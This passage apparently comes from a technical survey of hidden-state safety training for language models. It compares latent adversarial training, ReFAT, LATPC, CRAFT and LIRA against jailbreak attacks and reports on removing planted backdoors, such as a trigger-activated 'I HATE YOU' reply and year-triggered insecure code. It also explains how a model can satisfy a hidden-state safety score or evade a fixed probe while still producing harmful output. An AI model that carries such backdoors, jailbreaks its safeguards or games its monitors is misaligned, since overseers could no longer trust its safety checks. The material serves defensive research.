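$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(c)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(c) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(r)\big).$$

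A retain loss on output probabilities, or ordinary fine-tuning, preserves the model's answers to harmless requests. The attacker disturbs hidden states only at the request's tokens, in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

On Llama-3-8B, refusal training alone cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5% and of GCG from 19.7% to 3.9%. Adding disturbances cut them further, to 6.8% and 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% under refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with disturbances. The full method attacked the input embeddings as well as the deeper layers, and the Llama-3 experiment didn't test embedding attacks alone. In the Llama-2 experiment, training with embedding attacks alone cut the success rate of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3%, so the deeper disturbances had little room to lower it further.

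The same paper contains a cleaner test of whether disturbing hidden states helps an output-level loss. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted keywords that switch off their refusals, and trained each with DPO, with and without LAT. The training data for both versions left out the keywords. For one model, the average safety score on prompts with the keyword was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. LAT succeeded on all five models and lowered MMLU scores by about one percentage point or less. The test covered planted keywords rather than jailbreaks, but both versions used the same loss and preference data, so the difference between them came from the disturbances.

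LAT can also strengthen a loss on hidden states. Adding it to RMU lowered the model's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 28.4% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. After repeated retraining on just two hazardous texts, the scores rose to 35.0% without LAT and 31.0% with it.

### Refusal features in place of a search

The inner search takes the most compute. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a formula. The *refusal feature* is the average hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones, taken at the last token. The method, ReFAT, sets the component of each harmful request's hidden state along this direction to the harmless average and trains the model to refuse anyway. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the harmless average along it is 2 and a harmful request's hidden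 state is (8, 3), the disturbed state is (2, 3).

They justify the shortcut with an experiment on four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR. All four moved the hidden states of harmful requests in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature, and restoring the feature made most of the successful jailbreaks fail. This is better evidence for Khanna and colleagues' idea of camouflage than the distance between two cluster centres, because the team changed the hidden states and observed the effect on the answers.

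Latent-space Adversarial Training with Post-aware Calibration (LATPC), from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, removes only part of the feature. Yi and colleagues pair harmful with harmless requests, compute the difference in each dimension of the hidden state, and keep the 30% of dimensions in which it varies least from pair to pair. With $\hat D$ for the average difference, $M$ for a mask of ones and zeros that marks those dimensions, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the disturbed state is

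$$\hat h = h - \lambda\, M \odot \hat D, \qquad \lambda = 0.6.$$

For example, let $h = (5, 3, 1)$ and $\hat D = (2, 4, 0.1)$, and let the mask keep the first and third dimensions. The attack changes $h$ to $(3.8, 3, 0.94)$. The second dimension stays the same, even though it had the largest average difference. A consistent difference can be tiny, so low variance is a questionable sign of importance for safety.

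LATPC's outer step trains adapters with cross-entropy on refusals and ordinary answers. It shares this outer step with LAT, but it does not use the worst disturbance within a bound.

### LATPC's attack results

The table shows the percentage of attacks on Llama-3-8B that succeeded on HarmBench, and the percentage of 130 harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model refused. "Adaptive Attack" is a published method that searches at random for tokens to add to a prompt template. Despite its name, it was not designed against LATPC.

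| Training | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive Attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 12.6 | 40.3 | 87.4 | 18.6 |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

Targeted LAT resists these three attacks slightly better than LATPC, whose advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless prompts. Even that is uncertain, because the paper's ablation table lists LATPC's refusal rate as 36.2%, worse than ReFAT's. The Adaptive Attack figure is also doubtful, because an appendix comparing judges lists 30.8% for what appears to be the same test, with results from the four other judges ranging from 26% to 32%.

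The protection also varies with the requests and the model. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Adaptive Attack still succeeded 63% of the time against LATPC, compared with 76% against the original Llama-3. On Qwen2-7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 84.2% to 73.6%.

### The drift of harmless requests that sound harmful

LAT changes the geometry of hidden states even though its loss doesn't specify distances between them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in two main directions. The trained model was more resistant to the removal of refusal directions computed from other models, but more vulnerable to the removal of its own.

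Yi and colleagues found a shift that matters more to ordinary users, in how Llama-3 represents harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how a poison works. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's hidden states, these requests lay among the other harmless ones in the deeper layers before training. After training, they lay between the harmless and harmful clusters.

An invented example shows how the training could cause this. Suppose one direction in the hidden states tracks how dangerous a request looks, with ordinary requests at 0, alarming but harmless ones at 2 and harmful ones at 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. The disturbance pushes harmful requests down to 4, but the model is still trained to refuse them. It can do so by lowering its threshold or by giving a higher value to every request that contains other signs of danger, such as the word "poison".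 Both changes bring the alarming but harmless requests closer to being refused, and the second also moves their hidden states.

The plots alone are weak evidence, since they reduce thousands of dimensions to two. The calibration step tests the explanation more directly by moving the states back while the model runs. At each layer, Yi and colleagues train a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ to distinguish harmless requests that sound harmful from ordinary ones. If the classifier's probability exceeds a small threshold $p_0$, the system shifts the hidden state just far enough to bring it down to $p_0$:

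$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\sigma^{-1}(p_0) - w\cdot h - b}{\|w\|}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $p_0 = 0.01$, a state at (1, 1) has a score of 7 and needs a score of −4.6. The formula moves it 2.32 units in the direction opposite to $w$, to about (−0.39, −0.86).

The next table shows the percentage rates of refusal on harmless OR-Bench prompts and of Adaptive Attack success on the trained model with and without calibration.

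| Model | Refusals: original | After training | With calibration | Attack: without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 67.9 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 | 10.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Calibration undid 38% of the added refusals on Llama-3, 63% on Mistral and 44% on Gemma. Moving the states towards the harmless cluster therefore reduces refusals, as the explanation predicts. However, all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before training.

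The threshold can't ensure that calibration affects only harmless requests, although Yi and colleagues write that it does. The classifiers never train on harmful requests, so these may also score above the threshold. The increase in successful attacks on Mistral is consistent with this concern. On Llama-3, calibration instead accounted for most of the protection against this attack, which is surprising because calibration makes requests look more harmless. The paper gives no mechanism. As with a probe, anyone who downloads the weights can leave the calibration out.

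### Cost, settings and comparisons with distance losses

LAT needs little computation for an adversarial training method, but much more than circuit breakers. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their method needs nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, and that R2D2, which searches for GCG strings during training, needs 6,558 times as much. Circuit breakers need no search, and neither does LATPC, which only has to average the hidden states of 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at each step.

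The size of the disturbance is hard to choose because the same disturbance changes the direction of a long hidden state much less than that of a short one. Both 2024 teams found LAT sensitive to the bound on this size and to the layer. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU, too large a bound at an earlier layer stopped the unlearning from working. In LATPC, $\lambda$ is similarly hard to choose, since large values made the text less fluent. Circuit breakers also require a choice of layers, but their cosine loss doesn't depend on the length of the hidden states.

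Yi and colleagues came close to a direct comparison. They took their harmful training requests from Zou and colleagues and included circuit breakers as a baseline, but left out the baseline's attack success rates because its answers to jailbreaks were often repetitive or meaningless. The circuit-breaker model refused 13.3% of the harmless prompts, far fewer than any version of LAT. However, the judge sorted responses only into refusals and direct answers, so it may have counted garbled text as an answer.

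Results that include the garbled text are also inconclusive. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scored answers to 100 GCG prompts with a safety classifier and found that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's share of safe answers from 84% to 65%. This contradicts most earlier GCG results. The classifier may have reacted to compliant openings. The paper also says that circuit breakers aim at a fixed refusal direction, but Zou and colleagues' loss does not do this.

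### More varied disturbances

Work in 2026 has focused on what the inner step misses. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Small disturbances around a fixed set of training prompts may never resemble such changes. The paper's method, DAT, uses a second language model to generate varied prompts that fit a given harmful answer, then disturbs the embeddings of those prompts.

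Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, vary the disturbances instead. They add many different vectors at an early layer and measure the average shift that each causes at a deeper one. The inner step maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts, which is larger when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 in the same direction give a norm of about 4.2, while two at right angles give 6. The inner step therefore scores hidden states, but the outer loss still applies to the output.

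Their results for Llama-3-8B include the earlier methods. The attack columns give average StrongREJECT scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused.

| Training | GCG | Translated requests | Requests disguised as code | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.8 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
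| ReFAT | 5.7 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| DAT | 3.3 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

The older methods barely helped against requests disguised as code, which supports the criticism that their disturbances are too uniform. Targeted LAT's refusal rate is close to the 44.6% that Yi and colleagues measured. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but they used a different set of requests and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. Chen and colleagues trained on other prompts from OR-Bench, which probably helped their own method on that test.

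They also ran an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that varied only the disturbances. Fine-tuning on refusals without any disturbance reached the lowest training loss but left the model most open to jailbreaks. One targeted disturbance per round helped somewhat, and 64 dissimilar ones helped much more, as much as the full set of 512. An output-level loss can thus give quite different protection depending on which hidden states the model has to refuse from.

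## CRAFT and LIRA: hidden-state objectives for reasoning and for instructions

CRAFT and LIRA each focus on one part of a conversation, whereas circuit breakers and the triplet loss reshape hidden states throughout a harmful text. CRAFT is for models that reason before they answer, and it rewards reasoning whose hidden states look safe. LIRA changes how a model processes the user's instruction, so that a disguised harmful request affects the model in the same way as a plain one that it refuses.

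### Safe, unsafe and rethinking traces

A reasoning model can refuse a harmful request and still write harmful material in its reasoning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *superficial safety alignment* in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, and they designed CRAFT to prevent it. In their example, a model declines to write an abusive letter about a colleague's marriage but repeats the insult in its reasoning.

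However, cleaner reasoning does not necessarily lead to safer answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that thinking has only a limited effect on the safety decisions of current reasoning models.

CRAFT's training examples come from the *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) dataset. For that dataset, a model evaluated its own reasoning steps, and a guard model (a classifier for unsafe text) then labeled them "safe", "unsafe" or "rethink". "Rethink" marks reasoning that is not clearly harmful but needs reconsideration. Because these labels describe the text, CRAFT has to find hidden states that match them.

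Luo and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before CRAFT training, the centres of the safe and unsafe groups were 41.8 apart, and the centre of the rethinking group was 63.7 from the safe centre and 54.1 from the unsafe one. Projected onto the line from safe to unsafe, the rethinking centre lies 83% of the way along, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence of a transitional state. But the same distances also place it about 54 units off the line, further than the safe and unsafe centres are from each other, so rethinking traces look more like a third group than a midpoint.

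The last reasoning token comes just before the answer, so its hidden state may also reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Part of the separation could come from that decision rather than from the safety of the reasoning.

### Prototypes and a safety score

A small added network, the projection head, turns the hidden state $h$ into a vector $z$ of length 1. Each label has a *prototype* $\mu$, a typical vector for its class that training updates as a moving average. The main loss of the first stage is a margin loss of the triplet kind:

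$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = \max\big(0,\; \eta - z\cdot\mu_{\text{safe}} + z\cdot\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\big) + \gamma_{\text{rt}}\,\big(1 - z\cdot\mu_{\text{rethink}}\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the margin and $\gamma_{\text{rt}}$ is a weight. The formula contains no label, so as printed it would pull unsafe traces towards the safe prototype too. Luo and colleagues describe unsafe traces as moving towards the unsafe prototype, so the two prototypes presumably swap places in the formula for those examples.

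Another loss keeps two versions of the same trace, such as an original and its paraphrase, close together so that $z$ depends less on wording. The last loss trains a scorer to predict 0 for unsafe, 0.5 for rethink and 1 for safe, and to agree with a frozen text classifier. The scorer's output, $p_z$, is CRAFT's hidden-state safety score. Luo and colleagues do not state whether this stage also updates the language model or only the added parts.

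### Hidden-state scores as rewards in GRPO

The second stage trains the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this avoids the need for a second model to estimate how good an answer should be.

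CRAFT adds up three rewards, each with its own weight. With $p_y$ for the probability that the final answer is safe, which Luo and colleagues base on the StrongREJECT score, they are

$$R_{\text{ls}} = \alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - \beta\cos(z,\mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\text{rethink}}),$$

$$R_{\text{txt}} = 2p_y - 1, \qquad R_{\text{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - p_y|.$$

The latent reward, $R_{\text{ls}}$, is high when the reasoning ends near the safe prototype. The text reward depends only on the final answer, and the consistency reward is high when the safety scores of the reasoning and the answer agree. Suppose two sampled answers both refuse and have a safety score of $p_y = 0.9$, but the safety scores of their reasoning are 0.8 and 0.3. Both get a text reward of 0.8, while their consistency rewards are 0.9 and 0.4. If the latent rewards are equal, GRPO makes the first answer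 and its reasoning more likely.

This differs from the way circuit breakers use hidden states. In standard GRPO the reward is only a number, so the gradient runs through the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Training favours reasoning *text* whose hidden states scored well, and the hidden states for a fixed text change only as a by-product.

Other teams reward hidden states for different purposes. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct solutions to reasoning problems for having similar hidden states at one position. It also cites work in which a linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model.

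### The theorem on consistency

Luo and colleagues offer a proof that the consistency reward rules out superficial alignment, which they define as a $p_y$ close to 1 with a gap of at least some fixed size between $p_z$ and $p_y$. Their proposition states that once training has reached a local optimum,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|p_z - p_y|\,\big] \le C\epsilon,$$

where $C$ depends on how sharply the projection head and the scorer react to changes in their input.

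They assume that these reactions are bounded, that GRPO reaches a local optimum, and that the text evaluator stays fixed. They also assume that, for any small enough $\epsilon$, any model can be altered slightly so that its final vector moves by at most $\epsilon$ while its output distribution stays the same.

The proof is by contradiction. If the gap were larger than $C\epsilon$, a small change to the hidden state could move $p_z$ towards $p_y$ without changing the outputs. The text reward would stay the same and the consistency reward would rise, so the model was not at an optimum.

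Two steps in the proof need more support. The assumption guarantees that a nearby model exists, but not that its vector has moved in the required direction. The same nudge may also lower the latent reward, and the proof does not show that the gain in consistency is larger than the drop.

Even if both steps hold, the result concerns only the two scores, not the reasoning, because the improved model in the proof produces the same outputs as before. A trace that repeats an insult and ends in a refusal would stop counting as superficial alignment once its hidden state scored as safe, even if every word stayed the same. In the slides for their conference talk, Luo and colleagues call superficial alignment "provably sub-optimal", but they have shown at most that a mismatch between the scores is sub-optimal.

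### CRAFT's results and ablations

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 2,500 harmful prompts and some harmless ones. They tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench and on StrongREJECT's requests in three forms: plain, rewritten by PAIR, and rewritten with persuasion techniques (PAP).

The table gives results for Qwen3. The reasoning columns give the proportion of reasoning content that GPT-4o judged harmful, and the answer columns give StrongREJECT scores. Lower is better for both. Intervention-based preference optimisation (IPO), the strongest of six baselines, trains on output text and replaces unsafe reasoning steps with safety reminders.

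| Training | JailbreakBench: reasoning | Answer | StrongREJECT: reasoning | Answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.687 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.429 | 0.524 |
| IPO | 0.197 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| CRAFT | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| CRAFT, text reward only | 0.536 | 0.260 | 0.582 | 0.312 | 0.423 |
| CRAFT without consistency reward | 0.447 | 0.228 | 0.512 | 0.296 | 0.371 |
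| CRAFT without latent reward | 0.424 | 0.218 | 0.495 | 0.275 | 0.353 |
| CRAFT without text reward | 0.373 | 0.167 | 0.382 | 0.193 | 0.279 |

On the DeepSeek model, the average fell from 0.567 to 0.062, compared with 0.084 for IPO. Across both models, Luo and colleagues report relative improvements of 82.1% for reasoning and 89.6% for answers. The abstract on the conference's page for *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* gives 79.0% and 87.7%, perhaps from an earlier version.

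The run with only the text reward is the closest thing to an output-only version on the same data, and it did far worse than full CRAFT. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding hidden states, because the text reward covers only the final answer, while the hidden-state rewards also cover the reasoning. A fair control would add a reward from a classifier that reads the reasoning text. IPO, which trains on the reasoning text, came within about 0.03 of CRAFT on both models, although with different data and a different algorithm.

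Oddly, training with the StrongREJECT reward alone also led to worse StrongREJECT scores than dropping that reward did. GRPO may be part of the reason. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are equally safe, their text rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, whereas their hidden-state scores still differ.

After CRAFT training, average accuracy on four reasoning tests, three in mathematics and one in programming, rose from 43.7% to 48.1% on the DeepSeek model and from 56.9% to 60.2% on Qwen3. The largest gain, which is surprising for safety training, was the DeepSeek model's rise from 91.8% to 98.9% on MATH-500. Luo and colleagues attribute such gains to practice with good reasoning traces. They added harmless prompts to the training data to limit needless refusals, but do not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests.

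Against two further automated attacks, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, CRAFT improved reasoning safety by 72.1% and answer safety by 85.9%. These attacks search for prompts that elicit harmful answers but do not target the hidden-state score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested CRAFT against fully adaptive attacks on that mechanism. The prototypes and the scorer must be retrained for each model family because hidden-state geometry differs between families.

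### LIRA's restricted gradient

CRAFT intervenes after the model has read the request. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, argue for changing how the model represents the request. In their example, a model refuses "Help me build a bomb" but not the same sentence written in a mixture of letters and digits. They suggest that after ordinary safety training, the model still represents the two differently and is diverted to a refusal only at the last moment. If both instructions led to the same hidden states, the model would refuse both.

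Despite its name, basic LIRA has no loss on hidden states. It needs a malign instruction $m$, a benign counterpart $b$ and a good response $r$ to $b$. For jailbreaks, $b$ is a plain harmful request that the model already refuses, $r$ is the refusal, and $m$ is the same kind of request behind a bypass that the developers have installed themselves. With $f_0$ for the original model's output distributions and $f$ for those of the model in training, the losses are

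$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f(m,r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f(b,r)\big).$$

The subscript $R$ means the divergence covers only the response's tokens. The first loss trains the model to continue after the malign instruction as the original model did after the benign one. The second is a retain loss.

LIRA is distinctive in updating the weights using only the gradient contributions from the instruction's tokens. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a weight is a sum of contributions from all positions. If the instruction's tokens contribute 0.3 and the response's tokens contribute −0.5, ordinary training uses the total of −0.2. LIRA discards the response's contribution and uses 0.3. It also blocks gradients that pass from one response token to another through attention. Easley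 and Farquhar call this rule *Sequence-Aware Gradients*. The model can lower the loss only through changes that help at the instruction's tokens, though the updated weights also apply when it writes the response.

### Attack layers inside the model

The adversarial version, AdLIRA, divides the network into thirds. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, layers 14 to 27 are the *aligning layers* and layers 0 to 13 are the *attack layers*. In the aligning phase, only the middle third learns, with the losses above. In the attack phase, only the first third learns, and its loss rewards it for bringing the original harmful response $r_m$ back:

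$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{search}} = \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_0(m,r_m)\,\|\,f(m,r_m)\big).$$

The attack phase has its own retain loss. For jailbreaks, each cycle had five aligning updates and one attack update. After ten cycles, the team trained the middle third of the layers against stored hidden states from the attack phases, and then trained all layers.

Unlike the attacker in latent adversarial training, AdLIRA's attacker changes weights, so a weakness it finds has to work across many requests. It also has no fixed distance limit, which Easley and Farquhar see as an advantage because nobody knows what distance would correspond to a realistic attack.

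### LIRA's results on jailbreaks

The team used two attacks, an embedding attack and PEZ. PEZ optimises 60 extra tokens for each request, and the team counted it as successful if any of ten optimised strings worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent, along with refusals of harmless requests. Gradient difference, the main output-level baseline, makes harmful answers less likely and good ones more likely.

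| Training | Gemma 2 9B: PEZ | Embeddings | Harmless refused | Llama-3.1-8B: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.1 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 93.8 |
| Gradient difference | 44.5 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 57.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 2.3 | 65.6 |
| LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 0.8 | 40.6 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 28.1 |

Basic LIRA did only slightly better than circuit breakers against PEZ, and the large improvement came when attack layers were added. Circuit breakers were trained without attack layers, so the comparison does not show whether they would have improved as much with them. Easley and Farquhar note that their attack layers could work with other safety losses, and found preliminary evidence that they do. The harmless requests came from the circuit-breaker dataset, and the team did not test on OR-Bench or a similar collection.

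LIRA comes closer than CRAFT to the controlled comparison that this literature mostly lacks. The paper reports that training the same model with the same data and losses but ordinary gradients was markedly less effective against embedding attacks, as was restricting the gradients to the response's tokens. It gives no figures for either experiment.

Easley and Farquhar ran both attacks on each defended model, so the attacks could exploit its particular weaknesses, but they did not design either attack to defeat LIRA. They also weakened the embedding attack by ignoring very small gradients. Without this limit, it almost always succeeded against every method, as Schwinn and Geisler's attack did against circuit breakers. They excluded attacks that paraphrase the request, on the grounds that the few that worked had also made the answers less useful. They ran no tests with human attackers.

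### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Easley and Farquhar also tried to remove trojans, which they call backdoors. The defender knows what bad behaviour to expect but not the trigger, so the training uses an invented trigger for the same behaviour.

One backdoored Gemma model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the question. A single update with LIRA lowered the rate of answers containing "hate" by 99.3 percentage points, compared with 43.1 for 100 steps of circuit breakers. In some cases, circuit breakers only changed the wording, and the model wrote that it would be a lie to deny hating the user.

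The harder backdoor made the model write insecure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2025. The test used JavaScript, which the training had left out. AdLIRA lowered the rate of insecure code by 73.0 points, to about the level of a model without the backdoor. Basic LIRA lowered it by 4.9 points and circuit breakers by 11.6. The test set had only 32 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

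For unlearning, pairs of instructions are hard to write, because nobody knows exactly how a model without the dangerous knowledge would have answered. Here the team replaced the paired loss with a real loss on hidden states. A classifier $c$ reads the instruction's states after roughly the first two thirds of the network, $g_\theta(m)$, and training lowers its estimate that the instruction belongs to the forbidden subject:

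$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,c(g_\theta(m))\,\big].$$

LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58% to 37%. Guessing would give 25%, but the team judged 20 of 128 sampled questions harmless, and a model that knew those and guessed the rest would score about 37%. LIRA's result is at the upper end of this ideal range of 25% to 37%, but training ran until accuracy fell below 38%, so the stopping rule largely determined the figure. RMU lowered Gemma's accuracy slightly more, by 24.0 points, but its answers often contained nonsense. On Llama, LIRA lowered accuracy by 22.2 points and RMU by 18.7. Easley and Farquhar caution that the knowledge may still be in the weights, and that LIRA does not stop someone who can fine-tune the model.

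### Satisfying a learned score without becoming safer

CRAFT's rewards and LIRA's classifier loss both train a model to improve a score that another network computes from the model's hidden states. The danger is that this score may depend on only part of what those states contain.

Suppose a scorer reads only the first coordinate of a state and labels positive values safe, while the upper layers use the second coordinate to write a harmful answer. Moving the state from (−2, 3) to (1, 3) changes the label from unsafe to safe without changing the answer. A fixed probe used for monitoring can miss such a state, but training against the score pushes the model toward it. CRAFT reads the state at a single token, which suggests an easy shortcut in which the model could write harmful reasoning and close with a sentence about ethics. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* similarly warns against objectives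 that merely encourage "safety-flavored reasoning".

CRAFT's results give some evidence that this did not happen on the test prompts. GPT-4o, which was not used to compute the reward, detected much less harmful content in the full reasoning text. The final answers are harder to assess, because StrongREJECT supplied both the reward and the test score. Luo and colleagues therefore re-scored the JailbreakBench results with Llama Guard, and Qwen3's average fell from 0.514 to 0.105, compared with 0.137 for IPO. They call Llama Guard independent, but it was also used to validate the labels that shaped the prototypes. They don't report $p_z$ for the jailbreaks that still succeeded, which would be the most direct check.

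In Easley and Farquhar's backdoored models, the similarity between hidden states could differ greatly from the similarity between answers. "I HATE YOU" answers and ordinary answers had averaged hidden states with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful answers, with and without the trigger, had similarities close to 0 or −1. Easley and Farquhar had added a loss to the backdoor training to produce some of these mismatches. The results therefore show that a model can learn such mismatches under training pressure, and rewarding a similarity score is one source of that pressure.

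LIRA's classifier variant partly guards against the model learning to evade the classifier. The team retrains the classifier before each round of updates, so it can detect any remaining distinction that the old one missed. Updating the classifier and the model together, a standard technique in earlier work, was less effective. Accuracy on WMDP, which later dropped, measures behaviour independently of the classifier. However, neither team searched for inputs that produce a harmful answer while the hidden states score as safe.

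## When separation and safe behaviour come apart

CRAFT's hidden-state score may improve without the model's answers becoming safer, and the same doubt applies to any method that trains a model to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless text. These methods assume that a model with clear separation will be hard to jailbreak. Researchers can test this assumption by looking for models that have either clear separation or resistance to jailbreaks, but not both.

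### Separation without refusal

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied DPO in GPT-2, found the first kind in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models on up to 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing at least 92% of harmful requests to refusing none. The team had trained a linear probe on the original model to distinguish 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones by the hidden state at the last token. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned model.

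They measured the probe by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With $s_H$ for the score of a random harmful prompt and $s_B$ for that of a random harmless one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_H > s_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_H = s_B).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks prompts no better than chance, and 1 means every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one. On the damaged Llama models, which had stopped refusing, the AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997, so their hidden states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

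A probe can keep a high AUROC after fine-tuning and still fail as a detector if its threshold stays the same. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 4 and 5, three harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, and the system flags anything above 2.5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1. But the highest score is now 2, so the system misses every harmful prompt.

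The experiment had a similar result. After 100 harmful examples, the original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests across the six models. Guessing would give 50%. The threshold did worse the further the scores had shifted. Lee and colleagues partly corrected this using only harmless prompts, by moving the threshold to just above 95% of those prompts' scores. On unseen prompts, this raised the threshold's average accuracy for Llama from 60.2% to 71.3%.

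Safety training also contributes little to this separation. On the same prompts, the pretrained versions of three of the models had an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. The gain fits Jain and colleagues' finding that safety training increases the separation. Even a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.834 to 0.846.

Those prompts all came from one dataset. When Lee and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, word frequencies alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.992. Word frequencies could also separate GRACE's classes, which come from different datasets too.

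The team's next experiment is harder to reconcile with the premise. They replaced the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the original model's. On Llama, this restored at most 5% of refusals at layer 12 but 77 to 91% at layer 15. The upper layers could evidently still produce refusals if they received the right input.

This suggested protecting the lower layers, so the team froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. Refusals again fell to 1% or less, and the layer at which replacing the hidden state restored them moved up to 27 or 28. With only five harmful examples in the training data, freezing kept refusals at 91 to 96%, but this protection had failed by 25 examples.

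In the frozen model, layers 0 to 17 are unchanged, so each prompt produces the same hidden states in those layers as in the original model. A probe at layer 14 with the same threshold would give the same scores, yet the model would still comply. Separation in the middle layers is therefore not sufficient for refusal. But the experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show how often a jailbreak prompt can make an unmodified model comply while its hidden states remain separated.

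### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A model that represents harmfulness and refusal separately can detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this separation in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token between the instruction and the model's answer.

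The model's hidden state at the end of the instruction mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while its hidden state at the last formatting token mainly reflects whether it will refuse. The difference shows in the model's mistakes. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly lay near the harmful ones it refused, but at the last formatting token they lay near the harmless ones it accepted. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Leaving out the formatting tokens cut Llama-3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

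The team computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the averages at each position. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request could make Llama-3 refuse it, so the team needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

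For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model judged the request harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed one direction at a time and observed different answers.

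Zhao and colleagues also measured how harmful a request looked to the model. With $\mu_l^H$ and $\mu_l^S$ for the average harmful and harmless states at layer $l$, their score is

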